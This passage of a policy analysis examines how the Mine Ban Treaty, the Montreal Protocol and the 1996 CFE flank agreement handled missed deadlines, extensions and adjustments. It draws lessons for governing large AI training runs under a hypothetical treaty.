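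A group of states also examines these requests. France, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland reviewed Somalia's request in *Analysis and Draft Decision of Somalia's Deadline Extension Request* (Analysis Group for Article 4 Extension Requests, 2025). The treaty took effect for Somalia in March 2016, but its first report on its obligations did not arrive until October 2019. By then more than a third of its ten years had passed, and Somalia had given other members little information about what it needed to clear.

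Shorter extensions bring a late state back before the other members more often, but they do not seem to have made clearance much faster. According to the demining charity Mines Advisory Group (MAG 2026), the research project Mine Action Review found in 2026 that no member was on track to finish clearing by the treaty's review conference that September. The project thought nine states could finish by 2031 with enough money.

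### Whether extensions have become too easy

The ICBL, which campaigned for the Mine Ban Treaty, thinks members have used Article 5 extensions too freely. Its *Clear mines* describes an "alarmingly large number" of extensions under a clause meant for exceptional cases, such as continuing conflict or very heavy contamination. It argues that several states would probably not have needed more time if they had started earlier or worked more efficiently. The Falklands are a good example. Use by 40 of 63 states is also hard to reconcile with a clause meant for exceptional cases.

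But the number of repeat requests exaggerates the failure, because members have encouraged some governments to apply twice. A state that does not know how much of its land is mined should first ask only for the time it needs to survey it, then return with a plan based on the results. Türkiye's 2021 extension, for example, gave it time to survey its remaining minefields and required a completion plan by March 2025, which it submitted with its next request. Nigeria is at the earlier stage and received three years mainly to build up its demining organisation and find out how much land it has to clear.

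In its 2023 review, the Committee on Article 5 Implementation argued that requests had also given members detailed information and strengthened cooperation between affected states and their partners. It reported that the affected states it consulted saw no need to change the process. This is weak evidence, because the process had always given those states more time. The plans are a better argument, because an observer can use Cambodia's annual forecasts to judge whether it is on schedule. That would be impossible if Cambodia had missed its deadline and said nothing.

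The evidence that extensions attract funding is weaker. Affected states told the committee that lack of money was their main reason for missing deadlines, and a costed plan gives donors something specific to pay for. But donors have their own priorities. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), five donors provided 62 per cent of all mine-clearance funding in 2025, and Ukraine received 28 per cent of the total, while funding for Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia fell. diena.lt's *JT* reported that contributions to the UN's trust fund for mine action dropped from $125 million to $46 million over the seven years to 2025. Preparing a request also takes time and skilled staff, and MAG (2025) noted that governments often do this work under severe constraints.

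Mines Action Canada reported in *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* that more than half of the affected members reduced their known contamination in 2024. But The National reported that clearance was slowing and that states declared less land safe in 2025. The extension procedure has probably been better at producing surveys and plans than at making states finish clearing their land. The parties could put more pressure on governments that missed their own benchmarks without a good reason by giving them shorter extensions, as they already do when a request arrives late.

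The governments that decide on extension requests have had little reason to be strict, because the people who suffer most from late mine clearance usually live in the late state. Germany is no less safe if Zimbabwe takes another five years to clear the mines along its border. Under an AI treaty, a state that delayed stopping a training run could gain an advantage over the governments deciding on its request, so they would be much less likely to approve 40 extensions.

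### The withdrawals and Ukraine's suspension

The treaty lost members for the first time after Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Under Article 20, withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or lie close to it, and they cited the "security situation in our region", according to ETV Bharat's *Global Land Mine Casualties Hit a 5-Year High* (2026). Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028.

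None of the five needed more time to comply. None is on the official list of states with mined areas, and Finland and Poland had finished destroying their stockpiles about a decade earlier. Their governments had decided they wanted mines for defence, and an Article 5 extension could not have helped them, because it only postpones clearance and leaves the bans on using, producing and stockpiling mines in force. Applicants may cite poor security as a reason for delay when fighting keeps deminers out of a minefield, but not when a government wants to lay new mines.

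Ukraine could not lawfully leave the treaty while it was at war. Under Article 20, a state that is engaged in armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the conflict is over. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the UN that it had suspended the treaty's operation the day before, citing Russia's extensive use of mines. Austria, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland and several other members objected. In December the parties affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension and invited Ukraine to continue a "cooperative dialogue".

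Ukraine's best argument would have been a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, but it would be very difficult to show that the negotiators had not foreseen a war. Members promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and the withdrawal clause expressly provides for war. Ukraine therefore remains bound by every obligation in the treaty, including its deadline of 1 December 2033 to clear mined areas. The December meeting welcomed its updated clearance plan. Meanwhile, Human Rights Watch reported that Ukraine was producing and using new mines, including types that drones can drop.

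A government bound by an AI limit could be in a similar position if a rival outside the treaty began training a much more powerful model. It would want to exceed the limit itself, so another 90 days to count its chips would not help. If an extension was the only relief available, the government might claim technical difficulties and use the time to prepare a larger training run. Examiners who asked for a work plan and evidence of progress would have some chance of noticing. The treaty would also need a way for members to revise the limit or withdraw, and negotiators would have to decide how much notice a frightened government could be expected to give. The Mine Ban Treaty let five states leave within six months while they were at peace, and its wartime rule kept Ukraine legally bound but did not stop it from using mines.

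## The ozone treaty: changing everyone's schedule without a new ratification

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adjust the schedule for everyone at once, while members of the Mine Ban Treaty extend deadlines one state at a time. The Protocol, signed in 1987, originally covered halons, which put out fires, and CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. It now has 198 parties and controls many more chemicals.

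The parties have used this power almost entirely to bring deadlines forward. Countries that needed more time have relied on other parts of the treaty. None of those parts fitted Russia's case, and it missed its deadline by almost five years.

### How an adjustment works

The procedure is in Article 2(9), whose current text appears in UNEP's *Article 2*:

1. Panels of experts assess the science, the available technology and its costs, which they do at least every four years. The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments.
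2. The treaty's secretariat sends the proposed change to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties make "every effort" to reach consensus.
4. If that fails, they may vote as a last resort. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.
5. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the official treaty records, notifies the parties of the decision. It binds all of them six months later, unless the decision sets another date.

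For example, if 120 developing and 45 developed countries voted, a proposal would need 110 votes, including at least 61 from developing countries and 23 from developed ones. Neither group can impose a schedule on the other, and no single government has a veto. The original rule gave more power to the heaviest users of the controlled chemicals, because the two-thirds majority had to include parties that together accounted for at least half of total consumption. The parties replaced it in 1990, when they needed large developing countries to join. A similar rule in an AI treaty, with votes weighted by computing capacity, would give the United States far more influence than any other party.

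The parties have never decided anything by double majority. In July 2026 the head of the secretariat hoped that a dispute over committee seats would not come to a vote, which would have been the first under the Protocol, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The possibility of a vote may still encourage compromise, because a government that holds out alone knows the others could outvote it.

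An adjustment can change the size and timing of cuts only for chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment and new ratifications. They adopted one in Kigali in 2016 to control HFCs, refrigerants that do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Two island states had proposed the idea in 2009, and the amendment took effect in January 2019. In November 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported that 22 of the 198 parties had still not ratified it.

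An adjustment only changes limits that a state has already accepted, so it cannot bind a state that has not joined the amendment containing those limits. China, for instance, did not join the 1999 amendment on HCFC production until 2010, so an earlier adjustment of those production limits could not bind it before then.

Article 2(9) uses the phrase "adjustments and reductions", which leaves room for later dates as well as earlier ones. The parties have rarely loosened a limit this way. In 2018 they let developed countries use a small remaining allowance of HCFCs for a few additional purposes, such as servicing existing fire-protection equipment, without increasing the allowance.

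### The HCFC decision of 2007

HCFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do less damage to the ozone layer than CFCs, so the parties had given themselves decades to stop using them. By 2007 production in developing countries was growing quickly, partly because the Kyoto Protocol's carbon market had created a perverse incentive (IISD, 2008). Factories earned valuable credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making one common HCFC, so they had a reason to make more of that HCFC.

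Governments submitted six proposals for a faster schedule. The parties met in Montreal in September 2007 and agreed on these changes:

| Obligation | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries: cut in consumption by 2010 | 65% | 75% |
| Developed countries: end of consumption | 2030 | 2020, with 0.5% a year for servicing until 2030 |
| Developed countries: end of production | No date | 2020, with the same allowance |
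| Developing countries: freeze | 2016 | 2013 |
| Developing countries: cuts before the end date | None | 10% by 2015, 35% by 2020, 67.5% by 2025 |
| Developing countries: end of consumption and production | 2040 for consumption only | 2030, with an average of 2.5% a year for servicing until 2040 |

FacilitiesNet's *MOP-19 Sets Accelerated Phaseout for HCFCs* overstated the change for developed countries when it reported that they had moved their deadline forward by ten years. The old schedule already limited them to 0.5 per cent after 2020, for servicing only, and the new one let them keep that allowance until 2030. Developing countries accepted a much larger change. They had to freeze three years earlier and make large cuts in years when the old schedule required none.

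Developing countries also lost an incentive to expand production. The old freeze would have capped each country at its 2015 level, so a country that built more factories before then would have had a higher cap. UNEP's *Decision XIX/6* used the average of 2009 and 2010 instead, which still left two years to increase production, rather than eight. An AI treaty that capped each country's computing capacity at its level on some future date would create the same incentive, and governments can buy chips much faster than they can build chemical plants.

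All 191 parties at the time agreed by consensus, according to *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, which put the climate benefit at up to 16 billion tons of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2040. China told the meeting that it had "complex emotions" about the decision because of the cost to its economy. It presumably agreed in part because the decision promised developing countries enough money to cover their agreed extra costs. The change was easy for European governments because, as the industry body EFCTC noted, EU law was already stricter.

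The new schedule became binding on 14 May 2008, less than eight months after the meeting.

### Grace periods for developing countries

The original Protocol gave developing countries ten more years to meet its limits if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. They could increase their use in the meantime. Developed countries had to stop using CFCs by 1996, apart from exempted uses, and developing countries by 2010.

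Governments had to agree on this extra time before they signed, and a country did not need to show difficulty to receive it. The rule suited a problem that rich countries had caused, and it helped persuade poorer ones to join. But it also let factories in developing countries expand while factories elsewhere closed, which is partly why the parties had to tighten the HCFC schedule in 2007.

Since 1990, developing countries have received money as well as extra time to comply. Developed countries pay into the Multilateral Fund, which covers the agreed extra costs of complying, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. This gives developing countries less excuse for being late. But Article 5 lets a developing country notify the secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply because the promised finance or technology has not arrived. The other parties must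 then decide what to do, and may not start the non-compliance procedure against that country while they decide.

This rule makes the donors partly responsible for the deadline, and their contributions are shrinking. In May 2026 the treaty's experts estimated that the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Donors objected that the figures were based on the highest permitted use of the chemicals instead of actual use. allAfrica reported that the parties agreed in November on $695 million, nearly half of it carried over from earlier years. A developing country that misses its next target may therefore have a plausible complaint about funding.

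### Exemptions and methyl bromide

The Protocol also exempts some uses of a chemical after its general deadline has passed. Under the essential-use criteria the parties adopted in 1992, a use must have no feasible alternative and must be either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. CFCs in asthma inhalers met this test for years after 1996. Governments submit nominations, experts review them, and the parties decide how many tonnes to allow.

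The exemption for critical uses has a longer and more contentious history. It applies to methyl bromide, a gas that farmers and warehouse operators use to kill pests in soil and stored food. Developed countries were to stop using it on 1 January 2005. A government could ask for an exemption if losing the gas would cause significant market disruption and no feasible alternative existed. The government also had to show that it was trying to develop alternatives.

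Governments submitted the first nominations in 2003, for use in 2005, and the parties eventually approved about 16,000 tonnes for that year. The United States received 9,553 tonnes, mainly for crops such as tomatoes and strawberries. That was about 37 per cent of its 1991 use, above the previous limit of 30 per cent. Part of the American allowance had to come from existing stocks. Even so, the exemption largely cancelled the deadline in its first year.

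The amounts then fell steadily, because governments had to reapply every year or two and the experts could recommend less than a government requested. At the 2007 meeting, delegates praised each other for "significant reductions" in the exemptions. The United States last had an allowance in 2016, when it was 235 tonnes. By the early 2020s the parties were allowing less than 100 tonnes a year in total, partly for strawberry plants in Australia and Canada. Governments did not discuss critical-use nominations in July 2026.

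Another use of methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, has lasted much longer. Exporters fumigate goods with the gas to stop pests crossing borders. The treaty never limited this use, and no government has to justify it to the others. The treaty's methyl bromide experts reported in July 2026 that concentrations in the atmosphere had stopped declining because these uses continued "unabated", although effective alternatives existed. Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted that New Zealand and China had cut their consumption sharply, but India and Pakistan had increased theirs considerably.

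The comparison suggests that exemptions should expire. An AI treaty might exempt large training runs for weather forecasting or medical research. If developers had to reapply every year and show that a smaller model would not be adequate, the exemption would probably shrink as smaller models improved. A permanent exemption would attract any project that could plausibly be described as forecasting or medical research.

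The American exemptions also led to a lawsuit over how far the parties' decisions bind a national government. An environmental group sued the US Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more new methyl bromide than the group thought those decisions permitted. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that the decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. Adjustments have a firmer legal basis, because the Protocol expressly makes them binding and the Clean Air Act directs the agency to speed up American schedules when the parties speed up theirs. Congress would probably have to pass a similar law for an AI treaty's new dates to bind American companies without further legislation each time.

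### Kigali's two groups and the 2028 freeze

The Kigali Amendment gives ten developing countries a later schedule than the others: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They obtained it because they expected demand for cooling to grow quickly or doubted that other refrigerants would work in extreme heat.

| Step for HFCs | Most developing countries (Group 1) | The ten later countries (Group 2) |
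|---|---|---|
| Years used to calculate the baseline | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% by 2029 | 10% by 2032 |
| Last cut | 80% by 2045 | 85% by 2047 |

The ten countries may get still more time. In UNEP's *Decision XXVIII/2*, the parties asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a body of experts on alternatives, to carry out a review four or five years before 2028. The parties would then consider deferring compliance with the freeze by two years "to address growth above a certain threshold in relevant sectors". The decision does not define the threshold or specify how the deferral would take legal effect.

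The panel delivered its review in May 2024, and the possible deferral was on the agenda that July. In November the parties postponed the question. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/10* records that they noted several of the ten countries could have considerable demand for cooling equipment. They asked the panel to include an update on alternatives in its 2026 assessment report, covering supply problems, safety standards and costs. The panel had not published the assessment as of July 2026. In October 2026, The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* still gave 2028 as the date of India's freeze, and the parties do not appear to have announced a deferral at their meeting in Kigali in November.

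The parties have little time left to defer the freeze. They normally meet once a year, so they would probably next consider a deferral in late 2027. If they used an adjustment, someone would have to propose it six months before that meeting, and it would take effect only after the freeze had begun unless the parties set an earlier date in the decision. They could also leave the freeze in place and tell the treaty's compliance committee not to examine the ten countries for two years. They have already done something similar for certain air conditioners that use an HCFC in very hot countries. A short delay in deciding may not matter much, since countries do not have to report their 2028 data until September 2029.

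The Kigali review can only move the freeze later, unlike the EU's rejected readiness trigger, which could only have brought duties forward. If the parties do nothing, the 2028 date stands. A company in India therefore has to prepare for 2028, but it has some reason to wait if it expects a deferral. The deferral can last at most two years, which limits what the company could gain by waiting.

Iran, Iraq and Qatar had not ratified the amendment by November 2026, so they had no freeze to defer. Iran blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks on its infrastructure, according to Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026). Staying outside an amendment can be simpler than asking for more time under it, at least until other parties restrict trade with countries that haven't joined.

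Azerbaijan ratified only in 2026. That July it asked to use a later schedule that Russia and four other post-Soviet countries had obtained in 2016, saying it still had to calculate a baseline and write its regulations. Canada replied that the original countries had chosen that schedule themselves, without having to meet objective criteria. This weakened Canada's position, because criteria would have given the parties a principled reason to accept or refuse Azerbaijan's request. The parties agreed only to discuss it again in November.

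The parties were more careful with the exemption for hot climates. It covers three types of air conditioner in 34 listed countries, all of which have at least two months a year with a peak monthly average above 35°C. A country must give notice a year before its freeze begins and report the exempted amounts separately. The exemption lasts four years unless the parties renew it. The Multilateral Fund does not pay to replace exempted HFCs, so a government that takes the extra time gives up some funding.

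### Russia's missed deadline

Russia inherited a large CFC industry from the Soviet Union. Article 2(6) of the Protocol had already accommodated Soviet plans once. It let a country count the output of factories it had under construction or contract before September 1987, as long as it finished them by the end of 1990, when the Soviet five-year plan ended. But Russia had to follow the schedule for developed countries, and the treaty has no clause that lets those countries apply for a later date.

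In May 1995, seven months before the CFC deadline, the Russian prime minister wrote to the parties that Russia could not meet it. He asked for several more years and for financial help. The Soviet collapse had left Russian companies without the money to change their equipment, and some of Russia's neighbours reported similar difficulties.

The parties could have proposed an adjustment, but this would also have delayed the deadline for companies in Germany and Japan that had already prepared for it. They instead sent the request to the Implementation Committee, a group of ten parties that examines possible breaches. Russia had not formally reported itself under the non-compliance procedure, but the committee treated its letter as a self-report. The committee asked how much Russian factories were producing, who was buying their output and when production would stop.

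Russia's answers were incomplete. In December 1995 the parties noted that Russia would be in breach from January and asked for a detailed plan. They recommended international help, but only if Russia settled its reporting problems with the committee. They also let Russia continue to supply countries such as Belarus and Ukraine for their own needs, provided nobody re-exported the chemicals. This condition was meant to keep cheap Russian CFCs out of countries that had stopped making them, where smugglers were already selling them. Russia objected to the trade conditions, but the parties adopted the decision anyway, without a formal vote.

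Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects in developing and post-communist countries. It provided about $60 million in stages, after consulting the committee's findings. Russia sent more data, and in 1998 the parties recorded annual benchmarks for ending production and consumption in 2000. Several Western governments and Japan also helped pay seven Russian producers to close their CFC and halon plants. Production ended in December 2000, almost five years late.

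The parties never granted the extension Russia had asked for. Russia received help and a timetable but no new legal deadline, so it was in breach the whole time, as it and the United States later were under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The staged payments gave the parties leverage they lacked in the chemical weapons case, because Russia lost money if it stopped reporting. But Russian industry had shrunk so much in the 1990s that demand for CFCs would have fallen anyway, and it is hard to know how much sooner the factories closed because of the committee.

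The procedure also allows the parties to suspend a state's rights under the treaty, but for decades they did not. In November 2025 they suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs with other parties, which was the first suspension of this kind, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. UN sanctions had prevented the fund from delivering some of the equipment North Korea needed to stop using these chemicals, so the parties could not offer it what had worked with Russia.

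### How far this would work for AI

Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up. As the substitutes became cheaper, governments found it easier to agree on earlier dates. Even the ozone treaty has made slow progress where no substitute exists. Developed countries stopped making halons in 1994, but airliners still need halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. They rely on old stocks, which experts expect to run out around 2035. Aircraft now in production will need it for at least 50 years, and no government has proposed grounding them.

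An AI limit would be closer to the halon problem because nothing would replace a capability that the treaty forbids, although existing models could do much of the ordinary work that companies want. New refrigerants made CFC limits easier to meet, but better training methods weaken a computing cap, which is why MIRI's draft lets its thresholds change quickly. The parties would have to tighten the limit just as it became harder to obey, so being able to adjust it without ratification would be even more useful than it was for ozone.

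The ozone treaty's closest parallel with AI is concentrated production. Seven companies made Russia's CFCs and halons, and donors could pay them to stop. A few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them, so a new limit on supply could take effect quickly. However, chips that companies already own would keep working for years. Inspectors would also lack an independent measurement, like those of CFCs in the atmosphere, that could reveal a hidden training run. After 2012 scientists noticed that global emissions of one banned CFC had started rising again, and monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China.

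As with landmines, the largest difference from an AI agreement is what a country gains by being late. Russia's extra five years gave its factories some sales and caused a little extra ozone damage, which every country shared. If Russia had instead asked for five more years to train AI models above an agreed limit, its rivals would probably have wanted the training to stop before they discussed anything else, rather than responding with $60 million and a request for better data.

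The fallback vote would be difficult to transfer for the same reason. A government outvoted on HCFCs faces higher costs for air conditioners, and can leave the Protocol with a year's notice if it has been bound for at least four years. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to let other countries vote to change its deadline for stopping a training programme. They might accept a binding vote on less sensitive dates, such as the deadline for registering small clusters, particularly if experts reported that most countries needed another three months to trace them. They might also accept a rule that required a double majority to bring a date forward but consensus to push one back. A country that feared a rival's delay could then block it, but would have to accept that other countries could shorten its own time to prepare.

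## The 1996 flank agreement: new limits for a state already in breach

While Russia was missing its CFC deadline in the winter of 1995–96, it was also in breach of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). The ozone treaty's parties never gave Russia a new legal deadline, but its CFE partners agreed to a later date and looser limits. The CFE Treaty limited tanks and artillery, so Russia's neighbours had much more to fear from that delay than from the one on CFCs.

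### Limits on the flanks

NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed the treaty in November 1990. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could keep at most 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. States had to make their cuts in stages and finish by 17 November 1995. They exchanged data on their forces every year and admitted each other's inspectors.

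The Soviet Union could have met these totals by moving equipment from central Europe to the borders of Norway and Turkey. Article V therefore set separate limits on tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery in the northern and southern "flank" zones. After the Soviet Union collapsed, its successor states divided its share. Russia could keep 1,300 tanks in its two flank districts, around St Petersburg and in the North Caucasus, with 600 of them in storage.

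Russia accepted these limits in 1992, but they soon became awkward. The North Caucasus now bordered unstable new states, and the army had to find room for forces returning from central and eastern Europe. Defence Minister Pavel Grachev demanded a revision in June 1993, according to *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, part of a US inspection agency's history that the Federation of American Scientists republished. In September, President Boris Yeltsin asked American, British, French and German leaders for help. Ten days later, Russia's ambassador argued that international law let states suspend treaty obligations after a radical change of circumstances.

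Ukraine supported Russia because the flank rule forced Ukraine to base 60 per cent of its army on 40 per cent of its territory. Most NATO governments refused to change a treaty that states were still carrying out. Norway and Turkey, which border the two Russian districts, objected most strongly. FAS recounts that Russia kept raising the issue in 1994 without success.

In December 1994 Russia sent troops into Chechnya, in the North Caucasus, to put down a separatist rebellion. By the following spring it had far more equipment in the region than the treaty would allow. President Bill Clinton insisted in May 1995 that Russia meet the November deadline and raise any request for changes at a review conference in 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Alter Treaty to Save It*. Russia made no move to comply. In September NATO offered to take several regions out of the flank zone, but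 Russia rejected the terms. On the day of the deadline, the parties named Russia as non-compliant and endorsed an approach based on NATO's offer.

### What the parties agreed in May 1996

The review conference reached a deal in its final hours, on 31 May 1996. The deal, known as the Flank Document and reproduced in FAS's *Addendum to Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and Related Documents* (1996), gave Russia until 31 May 1999 to comply. It also removed the Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions, part of Rostov and a small area around Kushchevskaya from the Russian flank zone, and Odessa from the Ukrainian one.

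Russia's original limits stayed the same on paper but now applied to a smaller area. A new, higher set covered the whole of the old zone:

| Equipment in the old Russian flank zone | Original limit | Russian holdings, January 1996 | Limit from 31 May 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 1,300 | 1,897 | 1,800 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,380 | 4,397 | 3,700 |
| Artillery | 1,680 | 2,422 | 2,400 |

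Across the old zone, Russia now had to remove 97 tanks instead of 597, and 697 armoured vehicles instead of 3,017. It also had to meet the original limits in the smaller zone, but could do so partly by moving equipment into the regions the new map left out. The document capped armoured vehicles in each of the four main regions left out, to prevent large concentrations.

Redrawing the map let NATO governments say they had preserved the flank limits. Negotiators of an AI treaty could similarly leave the training cap at 10^24 FLOP but exempt certain laboratories. Unlike the 2011 chemical weapons decision, the Flank Document changed the obligation that had been missed.

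The January 1996 holdings also served as interim ceilings, so Russia could not build up its forces before the new deadline. Russia reported these figures itself. In September 1995 the US arms control agency had put Russian flank forces at 3,000 tanks, 5,500 armoured vehicles and 3,000 pieces of artillery. Russia may have withdrawn some equipment in the meantime, or the two governments may have counted differently. If an AI treaty froze a late state's computing capacity at the level it declared, inspectors would need to check the declaration first.

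Russia accepted up to ten additional inspections a year, covering the regions removed from the zone and sites with equipment it had promised to take away. The inspecting countries had to pay for these inspections. Russia also had to report on its flank forces twice a year instead of once, and more often for Kushchevskaya. States that had met their limits by January 1996 gained no right to exceed them.

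The inspections, reports and interim ceilings began immediately, but the new map did not take effect until every party approved it. Until then, the US government considered Russia still in breach (U.S. Senate, *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty*, 1997). Other countries therefore received more information before Russia received any legal relief.

The conference also dealt with a second missed deadline. Before signing the treaty, the Soviet Union had moved more than 50,000 weapons east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty covered. In 1991 it promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of them by the end of 1995. Six weeks before the deadline, Russia asked for three more years, citing the cost. It also said that weather had made the equipment useless.

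The other parties accepted a new target date of 2000 and an unusual form of evidence. Russia could leave tanks outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open, then invite experts to examine a random sample before it scrapped them. It could make up for a shortfall of up to 2,300 tanks with surplus armoured vehicles, and destroy the remaining tanks later as money allowed.

### Approval by thirty governments

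The Flank Document needed the approval of all 30 parties. They agreed to apply parts of it provisionally until 15 December 1996. Only 11 had approved it by then, according to the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Final document of the first conference*, and the parties extended the period to 15 May 1997. Eleven more governments approved it in the last three days, four of them on the final day, and it took effect on time.

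The Clinton administration initially refused to submit the document to the Senate but did so on 7 April 1997, less than six weeks before the deadline. The Senate consented on 14 May by 100 votes to none, according to Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 67* (1997), but attached 14 conditions.

Several conditions concerned Russia's neighbours. Clinton had to certify that NATO agreed the document gave no state a right to put forces in another country without that country's freely given consent. The secretary of state had to seek the immediate withdrawal of Russian forces that were in other countries without permission. The president had to report every year on compliance and on Russian withdrawals, according to Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*.

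Another condition required Clinton to submit for Senate approval any agreement adding parties to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. In the Congressional Record's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997), Senator Joseph Biden complained that this had nothing to do with the flanks but admitted that he lacked the votes to remove it. Clinton objected that several conditions intruded on presidential powers (White House (1997)). Two years later, Senator Jesse Helms questioned the validity of the flank agreement because Clinton had not submitted the missile-defence agreements. If a new deadline under an AI treaty needed Senate consent, senators could likewise use the approaching date to win concessions on an unrelated issue.

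### The countries near the flanks

At a Senate hearing in April 1997, Biden asked administration officials, "did you sell out the Caucasus in order to get Poland in?" NATO was preparing to admit Poland, the Czech Republic and Hungary, and some senators suspected the administration had made the deal to limit Russian opposition. Officials replied that without the agreement Russia would face no flank limits.

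Azerbaijan, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine worried about how Russia would meet its new limits. The agreement let Russia make full use of temporary deployments abroad and ask other former Soviet republics to give up part of their equipment quotas. Russia might move tanks into Georgia, for example, or press Georgia to give up some of its quota. The agreement required free negotiations and respect for sovereignty, but Russian forces were already in some of these countries without their full consent.

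Each of the four could block the document, and they used this power to obtain or record protections. Azerbaijan secured a statement from the conference chairman that Russia would not use the two provisions in Azerbaijan, and later an American statement supporting it. Moldova declared that its constitution prohibited even temporary foreign deployments. Georgia insisted that any arrangement on its territory must respect its sovereignty and constitution. These statements made it harder for Russia to claim that its neighbours had consented, though they could not remove Russian troops.

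The Baltic states had no vote, having left the CFE arrangements in 1991 because they feared that taking part would legitimise the Soviet military presence. They still benefited from the flank limits, which restricted Russian forces near their borders. The new agreement raised the limit on armoured vehicles in neighbouring Pskov from 180 to 600 (Lachowski, 2002, *The Adapted CFE Treaty and the Admission of the Baltic States*). Latvia's foreign minister, Valdis Birkavs, said that the Baltic states were "to some extent sacrificed for the benefit of general interest".

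Most countries could be in a similar position under the MIRI draft, which the United States and China could amend without them. If the two governments agreed to let one of them exceed the training cap for two years, Japan or India would face the same danger as they did. Giving every member a veto would protect these countries better, but collecting 30 approvals took almost a year in the CFE case. A treaty could reduce the harm from such a delay by starting extra inspections immediately, as the Flank Document did.

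### Rescue or reward

The case for the agreement was that the rest of the treaty was working. By May 1996 its members had eliminated more than 58,000 pieces of equipment and carried out more than 2,500 inspections. Russia had met its overall limits and was in breach mainly on the flanks. Alexander Konovalov, a Russian defence analyst, told the Los Angeles Times that declaring Russia a violator would destroy the treaty. A diplomat from a NATO country conceded that the treaty had been written for a Europe that no longer existed.

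Some Western analysts feared that the agreement would set a dangerous precedent, and defence officials complained that Russia had strong-armed its partners. The order of events supports them. Russia asked for changes for two years and got nothing, then received an offer once it was clearly going to miss the deadline. If NATO thought some of Russia's concerns were reasonable, addressing them in 1994, before the war in Chechnya, would have set a better example, though Norway and Turkey would have been hard to persuade.

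Russia also missed the new deadline. A White House report in March 1999 found that it had exceeded even the interim ceilings (Boese, *Russian Compliance With CFE 'Flank' Limit in Doubt*). Russia wanted to exclude the excess equipment, which it called militarily unusable. On 30 March, two months before the deadline, the parties provisionally agreed to raise Russia's armoured vehicle limit in the smaller zone from 1,380 to 2,140.

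Russia's July data showed that it was still above the existing limits in that zone by about 260 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 200 pieces of artillery. It had exceeded a limit and obtained a higher one for the second time. NATO governments were unlikely to press Russia about the excess because they did not want to endanger talks on updating the whole treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Not in Compliance With CFE Flank Limits*.

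That autumn Russia sent more equipment into the North Caucasus for another war in Chechnya. In November 1999 the parties signed an Agreement on Adaptation, which replaced the two alliances' ceilings with national and territorial ones and included the higher flank limit. This time NATO governments refused to ratify the change until Russia complied with it. Russia's own figures, collected by Lachowski, show what followed in the smaller zone:

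| Equipment | 1996 agreement | 1999 agreement | Holdings, October 1999 | Holdings, December 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,493 | 1,294 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,380 | 2,140 | 3,534 | 2,044 |
| Artillery | 1,680 | 1,680 | 1,985 | 1,557 |

In July 2002, NATO members accepted that Russia was within the 1999 limits, although some uncertainties remained (Boese 2002, *NATO Accepts Russian CFE Compliance, But Wants More*). Russia had met the 1996 limits on tanks and artillery in the smaller zone more than two years late, but was still 664 over the limit on armoured vehicles. Withholding ratification probably encouraged the reductions. Lachowski thinks Russia also wanted the updated treaty in force so that it could cover the Baltic states, which were about to join NATO.

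The parties to an AI treaty could likewise require a state that had missed its deadline to comply before they ratified a looser limit. They would have more reason to insist on this than the parties did in 1996, because a state that had trained a model above the limit would keep what it had learned even if it deleted the model, whereas Russia could withdraw its surplus tanks.

NATO governments continued to withhold ratification because Russia had not completed the troop withdrawals from Georgia and Moldova that it had promised in 1999. Russia called this link artificial, and the updated treaty never took effect. In July 2007 Russia gave notice that it would suspend the original treaty from 12 December. By then it was also angry about NATO's expansion and American missile-defence plans in eastern Europe.

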